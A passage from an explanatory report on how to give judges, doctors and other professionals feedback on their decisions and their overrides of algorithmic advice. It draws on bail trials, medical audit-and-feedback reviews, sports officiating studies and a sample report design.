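The most direct tests with judges are trials that Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang designed. Dobbie and Yang don't mention an algorithm in their published designs, so the trials test how judges respond to their own records rather than how they use algorithmic advice.

In *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, Dobbie and Yang (2020) registered the first trial, which was for about 50 bail judges in Texas. Half the judges would privately receive figures on how many defendants they released and how many of these stayed out of trouble, with separate figures by race and for people under 25. The researchers also planned public report cards showing, for example, how many people each judge detained and how much cash bail the judge set. According to the William T. Grant Foundation's grant description, also titled *Reducing Racial Disparities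 in Bail Decisions*, the judges would get an email with links every month or two, and the researchers would record who opened them, which is useful because feedback can't work if nobody reads it.

A larger trial followed. Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*, planned to assign about 180 judges at random to two equal groups and follow them for 24 to 30 months. One group would carry on as usual. The other would receive tips and regular reports, for example every six months, with two main figures:

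- The release rate is the share of defendants the judge released.
- The good-conduct rate is the share of those released who came to court and were not arrested again within three months of the bail hearing.

In January 2026, Dobbie presented results at Brown University. The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges' awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* reports that he ran a five-year experiment in two court systems. This is probably the same trial, although the student newspaper doesn't name it. Judges first answered a survey about their release rates and about how often white and nonwhite defendants got into trouble before trial. The researchers then gave them training and accurate statistics on their court and their own decisions.

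Many judges had mistaken beliefs about their own release rates and the racial gap in them. Seeing their records largely corrected these beliefs, but the judges kept releasing people as before, and the racial gap remained. Dobbie concluded that correcting beliefs would not be a complete solution to racial disparities.

This is important evidence because earlier studies had made researchers optimistic that accurate information would reduce discrimination. But we can't tell from a newspaper's account of a talk how precise the result is. With 90 judges in each group, a trial could miss a small effect. If the standard deviation of release rates across judges is 8 percentage points, a simple comparison of the groups would reliably detect a difference of about 3.3 points, but not 1 point. The researchers can detect smaller differences by adjusting for each judge's earlier release rate.

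The result also doesn't rule out that feedback made judges more accurate. A judge could release the same share of Black defendants and the same share of white defendants as before, but choose better within each group. The registered design includes misconduct among released defendants, which would help test for this, but the newspaper doesn't report the misconduct results. The result doesn't show how accurate the judges' overrides were, either.

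### Doctors who see how often they follow guidelines

Medicine has by far the most experience with showing professionals their record. In *audit and feedback*, someone measures how often doctors or nurses follow a professional standard and tells them the result. A family doctor might learn that she prescribed antibiotics for 40% of her patients with colds, while the best clinics in her area did so for 10%.

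Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, covers 292 randomized trials in the 2026 edition of *Audit and feedback*, with evidence up to June 2020. Most recipients of feedback were physicians, and the trials most often concerned prescribing or ordering tests. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no measures, the median improvement in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of them feedback brought no improvement or made practice worse.

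An average weighted towards larger trials was higher, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If 60 in 100 patients would have received the recommended treatment anyway, these figures imply that feedback to doctors raises the number to about 63 to 66. That may be well worth it when feedback is cheap and the treatment matters. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderately certain, partly because 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias. Many of the programmes also included teaching or reminders, which may have added to the effect.

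Some kinds of feedback seemed to work better than others. Effects were larger when doctors had been performing poorly, and when the figures covered the individual doctor rather than a team. They were also larger in trials where:

- The feedback compared doctors with top performers or a benchmark.
- A respected local colleague whom the doctors knew took part.
- The doctors could discuss the feedback instead of just reading or hearing it.
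- The doctors got help in using it and a specific plan for improving.

Comparing doctors with their colleagues' average had no clear effect, perhaps because half would learn they were already doing better than most. Surprisingly, effects were smaller when doctors received feedback repeatedly, but the repetition may not be the reason. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, and researchers may have used repeated feedback where habits were hardest to change. The evidence is stronger for comparing doctors with their peers instead of giving no comparison, and for helping them pick out the most important problems, because some trials tested these features directly.

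This evidence applies only partly to people who decide with algorithmic advice. Doctors in these trials usually had a standard to follow, and they did better by following it more often. A hospital could use the same approach to get doctors to accept more of an algorithm's recommendations, which would help if the algorithm is better than they are in nearly every case. But a doctor who has information the algorithm lacks shouldn't accept every recommendation, and she can't learn which ones to reject from her acceptance rate. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca draw a similar distinction between health workers, who must follow safety protocols, and managers at Zara, which deliberately let them depart from the recommended prices.

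### Trial judges whose sentences are overturned

Norwegian judges, who sentence without algorithmic advice, seem to change their sentencing after feedback. When an appeals court reverses a trial judge's sentence, she learns that higher judges disagreed with her about that case.

In *Feedback and Learning*, Bhuller and Sigstad (2025) found that Norwegian trial judges who had a sentence reversed on appeal then changed how likely they were to impose a prison sentence. Simply comparing judges before and after a reversal would be misleading, because those who get reversed may have handled more difficult cases, or may have just passed some unusually harsh sentences and been about to return to normal. The study instead relied on Norway's random assignment of cases to trial judges and then to panels of appeal judges. Some panels reverse more sentences than others, so two trial judges can pass similar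 sentences and one gets reversed only because her case went to a panel that reverses more often.

This shows that experienced judges can respond to feedback, but not that their sentences get better. The method relies on cases whose result depended on which panel heard the appeal. A judge who changes her sentencing after such a reversal may be learning what the law requires, or reacting to the views of the few appeal judges she happened to get.

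Judges may also have reacted to reversals and not to reports on release rates because a reversal concerns a case the judge can remember, comes from a higher court, and shows what that court would have done instead. Being overturned may be embarrassing, too. A bail judge who reads that her release rate is 7 percentage points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants doesn't learn which people she should have released.

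### Why a judge may know her record and carry on as before

Suppose the bail judge believed that she released white and Black defendants at the same rate, 75%. She then learns that she released 75% of white defendants and 68% of Black defendants. She accepts the figures, but a year later her release rates have not changed. She could have several reasons for not changing her decisions.

The judge may think the gap in her release rates is justified. Defendants in the two groups might differ in their charges or past records, and a comparison of release rates doesn't show whether she treated people with the same risk differently. Unless the report addresses this, she can believe the figure and still doubt that it measures discrimination.

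She may have similar doubts about the good-conduct rate, because she could raise it by detaining more people. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants and 68 of them behave well, a rate of 85%. If she then detains another 10, of whom 6 would have behaved well, her rate rises to 89% (62 of 70). If she knows this, she won't take a higher rate as proof of better judgment. Seeing her release rate next to it helps, because she can tell that the improvement came with more people in jail.

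Professionals may also have goals that the report leaves out. Zara's managers wanted to clear their stock even though the company paid them for revenue. A judge might care more about preventing violence than about preventing missed hearings, or she might care about treating everyone in her courtroom who faces the same charge alike. Learning her average release rate won't change these goals.

Habit alone could be enough. A judge who handles dozens of cases in a shift can't think about her yearly figures during each one. Zara's managers saw their revenue every week of the sale, on the same screen where they set prices, whereas a judge who gets a report every six months has to remember it at the right moment and work out what it means for the person in front of her.

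Researchers can learn something about these explanations by asking the judges. An early design for one of the judge trials in the AEA RCT Registry included closing questions about how judges had interpreted and used the information they received. It also included cases with imaginary defendants for judges to decide before and after the experiment. If judges changed their decisions in the imaginary cases but not in court, that would suggest that something about the courtroom was preventing them from changing.

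### Blame for the mistakes that everyone can see

A judge may also expect more trouble from releasing someone than from detaining them. McKay describes a case from August 2018 in which a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man charged with drug possession and a gun offence. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If that was a mistake, it stayed hidden and nobody could blame the judge for it, whereas people would have known she was the one who released him if he had gone on to commit a serious crime.

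Albright describes the choice with a simple model. The judge either lets the defendant go without money bail or sets money bail, in which case he stays in jail if he can't pay. She releases him without it if:

chance of misconduct × cost to her of misconduct < chance of detention × cost to her of detention

In an invented example, the chance of misconduct is 20%, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame and regret if she were responsible for it. Setting money bail would put the defendant in jail half of the time, and she would then suffer 3 units. Her expected blame and regret is 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 without money bail and 0.50 × 3 = 1.5 with it, so she sets money bail.

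Suppose she learns from feedback that defendants like this one have only a 16% chance of misconduct, which is lower than she thought. The first figure falls to 1.6, which is still above 1.5, so she sets money bail again even though her belief is now more accurate. The feedback would change her decision only if it lowered her estimate below 15%.

A recommendation can change her decision even if she learns nothing from it. If the law recommends release, she can say that she followed it, and she might expect only 7 units of blame if he commits misconduct. She still thinks the chance of misconduct is 20%, but her expected blame for releasing him is now 0.20 × 7 = 1.4, which is less than 1.5, so she releases him.

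Albright could test this in Kentucky, where court staff scored each defendant with a checklist. For example, it gave 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 points for having no settled local address. Judges saw only whether the score was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate groups, but made no recommendation for the high group. Judges could override the recommendation just by saying a few words.

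The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only about a third of those cases. Judges already saw each defendant's risk level, so the law gave them no new information about risk. If judges used algorithms only to predict risk better, their decisions should have stayed the same.

Albright compared defendants who scored 13, just inside the moderate group, with those who scored 14. Neither score carried a recommendation before the law, and only 13 did afterwards. Judges became more lenient toward defendants who scored 13, by the 30% to 40% mentioned earlier, but not toward those who scored 14. Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges, because some of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on the legislature.

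The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have followed the legislature's recommendation because they thought they should, even if nobody would have blamed them for departing from it. Comments from other settings make fear of blame a plausible factor. Albright quotes a school therapist who worried about her liability if she let a student go after an algorithm had rated the student high risk. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city became harsher after an arrest for serious violence, which also fits fear of blame.

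The cover that a recommendation gives judges for lenient decisions doesn't work equally well for every judge or defendant. Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people went to jail or prison. Judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

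The brief and Albright's study can both be right. Albright measured whether judges set money bail for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, while the brief covered incarceration overall. Some defendants can pay their bail, so setting bail less often doesn't reduce the number of people in jail by the same amount.

Blame may explain why the judges in Dobbie and Yang's trials didn't change, but that is still a guess, because the trials weren't designed to test blame and Albright didn't test feedback. If blame is the reason, more accurate figures on a judge's past decisions won't help much while she still expects to be blamed for every release that goes wrong. Feedback could even make her more cautious if a court publishes how many of the people she released were arrested again, because the court has no matching figure for the people she detained who would not have been arrested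 again if released.

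## What should a feedback report show, and when?

A badly chosen report can make decisions worse. For example, a judge who reads only about the releases that went wrong has a reason to release fewer people, even if most of her releases were right. Researchers don't seem to have compared different kinds of report on people's overrides, so most of the evidence on what to include comes from studies of doctors, sports officials, online workers and players of a computer game.

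### Single cases or a summary

People can easily connect the outcome of a single case with their decision, but they may react to it only briefly. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call. A camera system then shows the crowd where the pitch went and overturns the call if it was wrong. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that after an overturned call, umpires adjusted their next calls near the same edge of the strike zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game.

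Single cases can also be a misleading sample. Players made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, and the system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. An umpire who judged himself by these calls would think he was wrong more than half the time, but players challenge only about four of the more than 100 calls in a game. A hospital that discusses only the cases that led to complaints gives its doctors a similarly misleading sample.

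A summary avoids this problem, but the judges in Dobbie's experiment read theirs and kept releasing people as before. A reasonable compromise is to start with the summary and add a few of the case files behind it, drawn at random from both the overrides that went well and those that went badly. The judge can then see what she was thinking at the time, and the worst case of the year is unlikely to dominate the report.

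### The algorithm's record on the same cases

Showing people their own record can correct an inflated view of their judgment. *Annie, Are You Okay* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who overestimated their performance relied too little on an accurate AI. But that record doesn't show whether the algorithm would have done better.

Feedback in medical trials usually compares doctors with other doctors. *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback*, a review of 146 trials, found that 60.3% did this, while 11.0% used an explicit target and 9.6% used the recipient's own past performance. Only eight trials gave a reason for their choice. When someone decides with an algorithm, a report can compare their decisions with the algorithm's recommendations, which is fairer because both cover the same cases.

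The two records belong side by side, because either one alone teaches the wrong lesson. In the example of 200 bail cases, the judge got 160 right by overriding the algorithm only when she had private information. Suppose the court now sends her one of these lists:

- The algorithm's errors: this list has 50 cases, so she decides to trust the algorithm less. If she always goes by her own first view, she will be right in only 140 cases.
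- Her own mistaken overrides: this list has 10 cases, and following the algorithm would have avoided every one. If she stops overriding, she will be right in only 150 cases.

Both lists are accurate, but both lead her to do worse. She needs to see whether she or the algorithm was right each time they disagreed, with separate totals for routine files and files with private information.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in about 305 of every 1,000 decisions, 208 times when it was right and 97 times when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong 250 times, they followed its wrong advice 153 times. Someone who saw only a list of the AI's errors would conclude that participants followed it too readily, but a list of their overrides would show that more than two thirds were mistakes.

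A single score for good use of advice can also hide this. As the researchers added more detail to the advice, the share of decisions in which participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Almost all of this increase came from participants agreeing with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, rather than from choosing better when to agree.

A strong overall result for the algorithm may encourage people to follow it in every case. *Engaging with AI* (2025) suggests that showing past performance probably led people to rely more on an AI even when it was wrong. Splitting the comparison by type of case should reduce this risk.

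### Which decisions to include

A report on overrides alone is short and covers the decisions where the person made a difference. But she can make her results look better just by overriding less, and the report leaves out the times she gave up a correct view to follow bad advice. Adding a line on the decisions where she followed the algorithm deals with the first problem. To catch the times she was wrongly talked out of her view, the report also needs a record of what she thought before she saw the advice.

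The report should separate overrides by direction, because outcomes are often visible in only one direction. It can also split them by type of case, but a year of overrides is probably enough for only one such split.

### Who sees the report, and how often

People use advice differently when someone can see whether they follow it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with help from an AI. An evaluator's ratings influenced who would get a second, better-paid job. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

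Workers switched to the AI in 30.5% of cases when their switching was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was also lower when switching was visible (76.4% versus 79.1%), so they had not become more selective about when to switch. They seemed to fear that relying on the AI would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment, even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to consider only expected accuracy. The fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked workers to rate each other, they penalized three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

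A public table of override rates could lead people to override more, just to look independent. In a court, it might lead judges to override less if they expect blame for departing from a recommendation. Showing the report only to the person it describes avoids both pressures but makes the report easier to ignore.

The evidence conflicts on how often to give feedback. Researcher Jamie Brehaut and his colleagues recommend regular feedback over one-time feedback, according to Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *15 tips for giving feedback to health-care providers*. But Cochrane linked repeated feedback to smaller effects. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) notes that the frequency of feedback can have counterintuitive effects on people who decide how much stock to order.

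Reports should not be too frequent, because luck affects results more over short periods. Suppose a judge releases 5 people a month against advice and is right 70% of the time. In any month, there is a 16% chance that at least 3 of the 5 releases go wrong. With monthly reports, she would see about two such months a year and might become stricter after each one, even though her judgment had not changed. A yearly report would cover 60 releases and vary much less, as would a half-yearly report covering the past 12 months. Either report should include only cases old enough for their outcomes to be known.

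### A sample report

This invented report is for the judge from the earlier scoring example, who overrode the algorithm 100 times in a year. "Right" means that a person she released came to court and was not arrested again, or that a person she detained would have missed court or been arrested again.

| | Cases | What happened | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Released against a recommendation to detain | 60 | You were right in 42, the algorithm in 18 | Your long-run accuracy is probably between 57% and 80% |
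| 2. Of these, you had noted a fact the algorithm lacks | 30 | You were right in 24, the algorithm in 6 | 63% to 90% |
| 3. Of these, you had noted no such fact | 30 | You were right in 18, the algorithm in 12 | 42% to 75% |
| 4. Detained against a recommendation to release | 40 | Unknown | You were probably right about 0 to 20 people |
| 5. All overrides | 100 | 42 right, 18 wrong, 40 unknown | 42 to 62 right |
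| 6. Followed the recommendation | 200 | 140 releases went well, 20 went badly, 40 detentions unknown | |
| 7. For future cases | | Don't treat a missing telephone number as a reason to detain someone. You detained 14 people without one against advice. In this court, released people without a number failed about as often as others with the same risk score (15% against 14%). | |

Line 1 compares her with the algorithm in the cases where they disagreed and the outcome is known. The range allows for luck in a sample of 60. Since the whole range is above 50%, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, these releases did more good than harm.

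Lines 2 and 3 test whether her private information helps. Their ranges overlap a lot, so she can't conclude much from the gap between 80% and 60%. The report prints both lines because the gap may become clearer as she adds more years.

Line 4 shows "unknown" where a simpler report might have a blank or a zero. The range of 0 to 20 comes from the earlier comparison with a more lenient colleague and suggests that she was wrong about at least half of these people.

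Line 5 adds the known outcomes to the range from line 4. It gives no single accuracy figure because 42 out of 60 would leave out the detentions and 42 out of 100 would count them all as mistakes. Line 6 lets her see whether her overrides fell because she followed advice in more of her decisions.

Line 7 is the only part that suggests what to do differently. It draws on the whole court's cases because her own are too few, and it concerns something she can control. AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, similarly warns in its guide to reports for doctors that figures for a whole hospital may not help a doctor who works in one unit. Reports often lack such a suggestion. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, a review of 62 older medical studies, found that the feedback in 61% of them included no explicit goal or plan.

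The suggestion could still be wrong, because judges may have detained the riskiest of the people who had no telephone number. Those they released would then be safer than the group as a whole. The court should check whether the pattern also holds in the cases of judges who release nearly everyone.

### How to derive a tip from past decisions

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to find such suggestions automatically. They tested it in a computer game where players run a kitchen and try to complete four burger orders in as few steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, and the player assigns these tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds.

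The method has four steps:

1. Record how people play without help.
2. Train a program to play very well, and use it to estimate *Q*, the best result a player can still expect after taking a given action in a given situation.
3. List simple rules of the form "in this situation, do this", and score each one on the recorded games.
4. Drop rules that rarely apply or that the program itself often breaks, and turn the best one into a short tip.

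The score of a rule is roughly:

value of a tip = average per game of the sum of [Q(action under the tip) − Q(action the player took)]

Suppose a player leaves the server idle at one point and can then finish in 37 steps at best. If she could have finished in 35 by giving the server a burger to cook, a tip to do so scores 2 steps for that moment. A tip scores highly overall if it corrects mistakes that are common and waste many steps. The calculation assumes that players who follow the tip will face much the same situations as before.

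In the harder version of the game, players had two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 1,011 people to receive no tip or one of three tips for these last four rounds. One tip came from the new method. Another was the one that earlier players most often recommended, and the third came from a simpler program that looked for actions typical of the best strategy without considering how much each one mattered. *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* gives the average number of steps:

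| Tip | Steps in the final round | Players who reached the best possible 34 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | Under 1% |
| Earlier players' tip: server should cook once | 37.6 | Under 1% |
| Simpler program's tip: sous-chef should plate twice | 38.4 | Under 1% |
| New method's tip: server should cook twice | 37.1 | 19% |

The average gain was only 0.7 steps, but that closed nearly a fifth of the gap between the results of players without a tip and the best possible result. The new tip also helped some players find parts of the best strategy that it didn't include.

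The simpler program's tip was correct but lowered performance, probably because players couldn't fit it into the rest of their plan. A judge could have the same trouble with a report that shows only where she most often differs from the algorithm, since those disagreements may not be the ones that matter. Experienced people don't necessarily give better tips. Even the best earlier players recommended having the server cook once, which rules out the best strategy.

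Many players didn't follow the new tip at first. Having the server cook seemed wrong because she cooks slowly, but it frees the sous-chef for other work. The share who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds, but stayed below the share who followed the earlier players' more intuitive tip. Some players later wrote that they had ignored the new tip until they got into difficulty and tried it.

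Pushing people to comply didn't help much. In a follow-up with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some players the maximum bonus for following the tip in the first two rounds without the chef. In the final round, after this pay ended, these players' compliance was 18% higher than that of people who only saw the tip, but they finished just 0.4 steps faster. Adding a message that most of the best players followed the tip removed that gain. A hospital that pays doctors to accept an algorithm's advice could similarly raise acceptance without improving decisions much.

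A feedback report should include both a tip and a score. The tip gives a person something to try, which a score alone doesn't, and the score can show whether the tip is working. Players without a tip could learn from their own results, but almost none found the best strategy.

Finding good tips about overrides would be harder than in the game, where Bastani and colleagues could calculate the best strategy. A court doesn't know how detained people would have behaved if released. When nobody knows the best strategy, Bastani and colleagues suggest learning from the records of the best performers. A court that tried this would also have to guard against rules that look good by chance, for example by finding rules in half of its records and testing them on the other half.

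### Feedback written by an AI

An AI could write the report and comment on the reasons a person gave. Recent studies suggest that this can help, but that many people will ignore it or not notice its effect.

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), people made investment decisions with one assistant that commented on their reasoning and another that recommended trades. The assistant that commented on their reasoning improved their decisions more, but people often didn't recognize its contribution. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) found that just offering learners AI-written feedback did not significantly improve their test results.

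*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers emailed authors a private link to AI-written comments on their manuscripts. The share of manuscripts that authors revised rose from 3.9% to 4.4%. None of these studies gave people feedback on when they had been right to override an algorithm.

### Gaming and defensive decisions

A judge can improve her report without making better decisions. Suppose her court starts ranking judges by line 1. She could raise her accuracy from 70% to 80% by no longer making the 30 releases in line 3. That would prevent 12 failures, but it would also jail 18 people who would have stayed out of trouble. Because those detentions would follow the algorithm's advice, they would not count as overrides and would appear only in line 6, as more unknown outcomes.

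The ranking would also discourage her from taking difficult cases. The report could adjust for difficulty by comparing her results with what colleagues achieved in similar overrides. Suppose colleagues are right 80% of the time when they have noted a fact the algorithm lacks, and 50% of the time when they haven't. If her 60 releases were split evenly between the two kinds, she would be expected to get 39 right, and she actually got 42. Another judge who made 60 releases, all of the easier kind, would be expected to get 48 right. If he got 46, the adjustment would rank her above him, although her raw success rate is lower (70% against 77%). The adjustment can't account for difficulties that nobody recorded, and differences this small could easily be luck.

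Gaming may be less of a problem when the report carries no rewards or penalties. According to *Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services*, researchers have reported almost no harmful side effects from giving doctors feedback with no money attached, in sharp contrast to financial incentives. This is only weakly reassuring, because researchers who don't look for gaming are unlikely to find it.

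People may also become defensive and avoid whichever mistake causes them more trouble. After professional tennis introduced camera review in 2006, a wrong call of "out" was especially awkward for officials because it had already stopped play, and the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared calls at tournaments with and without review. For balls landing within 20 mm of the line, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often under review and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often.

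The officials weren't less accurate overall, so a report on overall accuracy wouldn't have shown the change. In bail decisions, the awkward mistake is releasing someone who is then arrested. A report that leaves out line 4 would make that mistake even more prominent, and the judge could respond by detaining more people.

### Keeping reports out of appraisal

Organizations can easily use the same records for both teaching and supervision. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the US Social Security Administration used data on the decisions of its disability judges to improve feedback and training. Federal News Network's *Teresa Pfender, Appeals Officer, Office of Appellate Operations, SSA* (2015) reported that judges did better on 35 of 84 performance measures, though with that many measures some would improve by chance.

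The Social Security Administration's Insight software flags possible errors and gives judges feedback on quality. But analysts in the agency's appeals office use the same software when they recommend whether to uphold or reverse judges' decisions (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019). The agency also monitors judges' productivity and acts when they fall short, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A judge may therefore reasonably doubt that the agency uses data on her decisions only to help her learn.

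An organization can reduce this fear by keeping individual reports out of decisions about pay, promotion and discipline, and giving managers only group totals. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (2025) describes a trial at a 2025 machine-learning conference that took a similar approach. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the AI's comments on a review, and the comments played no part in deciding which papers to accept.

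People should also be able to respond when a report is wrong or leaves out something important. The Social Security Administration's *Appeals Council Feedback Initiative* (2023) lets judges raise concerns about the orders that send cases back to them. A bail judge could use a similar channel to point out that a defendant missed his hearing because he was in hospital.

But a public body may not be able to keep such records private. Congress encouraged the SSA Office of the Inspector General's audit, *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), which examined why some judges grant far more claims than others. A court should tell judges from the start who could demand their reports. The court may also need to investigate a judge whose overrides seem to be causing serious harm. Other judges will have less reason to fear their own reports if it does this through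 a separate review, with published grounds for opening one and a chance for the judge to respond.

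## How could a decision process be arranged so that people can learn from it?

A court can send its judges useful reports only if it has kept the right records. For example, to tell a judge how often she was right when she knew something the algorithm didn't, it needs to know what she thought before she saw the algorithm's advice, why she overrode it and what happened to the defendant. It can't reconstruct her initial view or her reasons a year later, so it has to record them as she decides.

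### Asking for a first view

If a radiologist sees an AI's diagnosis together with the image, nobody can later tell what she would have concluded alone. Von Felten and colleagues list four things that can happen when her first view and the advice differ and one of them is right:

| First view | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | She kept her own correct view |
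| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Bad advice talked her out of a correct view |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Good advice corrected her |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She rejected good advice |

If a hospital doesn't record a clinician's view before she sees the AI's advice, it can still count the cases where she rejected the advice. But when she and the AI are both wrong, it can't tell whether the advice led her to abandon a correct view or she had already made the same mistake.

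Asking people to record their own view before they see the advice may make them use it less. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's findings straight away, and the others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. This didn't make the task take longer, but the radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing its findings. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

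Asking radiologists for a first view before they see the AI's findings could make them less accurate, because the AI was more accurate than they were. In the experiment this effect seems to have been small. Radiologists who saw the findings straight away were only marginally more accurate, because they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. The experiment had only 19 participants, so the results could easily differ in another workplace. A hospital worried about losing accuracy could ask for a first view in a random fifth of cases, which would still show roughly how often the advice helps.

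### Asking for a reason

A judge who overrides the algorithm could choose a reason from a short list before she closes the case:

- I know a fact that the algorithm lacks (with a space to say what it is).
- I think the algorithm gives too much or too little weight to a fact it has.
- I accept more or less risk than the recommendation does.
- None of these.

When a judge cites a fact to explain why she disagrees with the algorithm, the court can use outcomes to test whether that fact predicts anything. If judges often cite the same fact and are usually right, the algorithm's developers could add it to the algorithm. If she disagrees because she tolerates less risk, the court should discuss its policy with her instead. Judges should also be able to report that they had only a hunch, so that they don't have to invent a reason.

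The list of reasons has to be short because even 100 overrides a year are too few to evaluate many reasons separately. Choosing a reason takes seconds, but some judges may override less often to avoid the extra step, and they could drop good overrides as well as bad ones. A court can check for this by comparing override rates before and after it introduces the question. It should also treat the answers with some caution, since people don't always know why they made a decision.

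### Following the case to its outcome

Someone then has to connect the decision with its outcome, which is often in another organization's records. Suppose a doctor dismisses the algorithm's flags for 100 patients, and 10 of them turn out to have cancer. If 4 of those 10 go to a different hospital for treatment, her hospital will record only 6 mistakes and calculate that she was right 94% of the time, when the correct figure is 90%. The hospital could link its files to a regional cancer registry, but this takes staff time and requires it to share private medical data.

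The hospital should also set a date for counting each outcome, so that it doesn't count late outcomes as successes. It should store the algorithm's version with each decision, so that it doesn't mix up the records of different versions. When it reports the results to the doctor, it can put her own note beside each sample case.

### Checking some cases at random

Keeping better records won't reveal an outcome that nobody checks for. Suppose a clinic rates 2,000 patients a year as low risk and sends them home, but 2% of them have the disease. If it gives a random 5% of them an extra test, it will test 100 patients a year and find 2 cases on average.

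If a clinic randomly tests 100 of 2,000 patients, 40 of whom have an illness its doctors missed, there is a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that it will find no cases. The clinic might then wrongly conclude that its doctors miss nobody. It would need about 150 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and about 750 to estimate the rate of missed cases to within 1 percentage point either way.

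The clinic can learn more about overrides from the same 100 tests by using more of them where the doctor overrode the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm had flagged 100 of the 2,000 patients, and these patients are more likely to be ill:

| | Flagged but sent home | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 1,900 |
| Patients with the disease | 15 | 25 |
| Tests, at 5% of each group | 5 | 95 |
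| Cases found on average | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Tests, if split evenly | 50 | 50 |
| Cases found on average | 7.5 | 0.7 |

With an even split, the clinic can estimate reasonably well how often its doctors wrongly dismiss a flag. But it then has to weight the results, because each case among the flagged patients stands for 2 patients and each case among the others for 38. Without the weights, the clinic would think that about 8% of the patients it sends home are ill, four times the true figure.

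The doctor also needs weighted results. In the earlier biopsy example, she lost confidence in a better algorithm because she saw its false alarms but not the healthy patients it had correctly cleared. If she learns the outcomes of a random 5% of the patients she sends home and counts each one once, she will still lose confidence. Counting this way, she would have to check about 27% of them to keep her confidence. If she instead counts each checked patient as 20 patients, 5% is enough on average. A report can show her results that are already weighted.

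Whether a random check is acceptable depends on what it does to the person. An extra blood test or a second reading of a scan is usually easy to justify if the patient consents, because it is safe and may find something the doctor missed. A random biopsy is much harder to justify, since it can injure a patient who is very unlikely to benefit. A lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, but it should keep the loans small, because a default hurts the borrower as well as the lender.

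A court should never detain someone in order to learn. Detention takes away the person's liberty and prevents the court from seeing what they would have done if released. To learn more, the court would have to release more people. One fair way is to have a second judge review a random sample of detentions and release anyone that judge thinks should be free, so that every release reflects a judge's own view of the case. However, the court would learn only about people the second judge was willing to release, who are probably safer than those who stay detained.

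### Practising on old cases

A new judge could practice on closed cases, where the court already knows the outcomes and her mistakes would not harm any defendant. For each case, she would record her own view, see the algorithm's recommendation, make a final decision and immediately learn what happened. At three minutes a case, she could do 60 in an afternoon. If the court picks cases where judges and the algorithm often disagree, she could see as many informative outcomes in a few afternoons as she would in a year of live work.

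A judge can also draw the wrong lesson from a practice set. In the earlier example of 200 bail cases, the algorithm was right in 75% of all cases but in only 58% of those where the judge disagreed with it. A judge who practised only on disagreements could conclude that the algorithm is barely better than a coin flip, so the court should tell her how it chose the cases. The practice set also has outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. And closed files don't record how defendants behaved in the courtroom, so she can't use them to learn whether her impressions of people are accurate.

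Experiments give some reason to expect that practice will carry over to new cases, at least for a while. In the last juror experiment by Sieck and Arkes, working through their practice results led students to use the equation more on new cases, but did not make them better at choosing when to disagree with it. The test came soon after the practice, so it could not show whether the effect lasts. A court could find out by giving practice to a random half of its new judges and comparing the two groups' real decisions six months later.

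### Help with this case or lessons for the next

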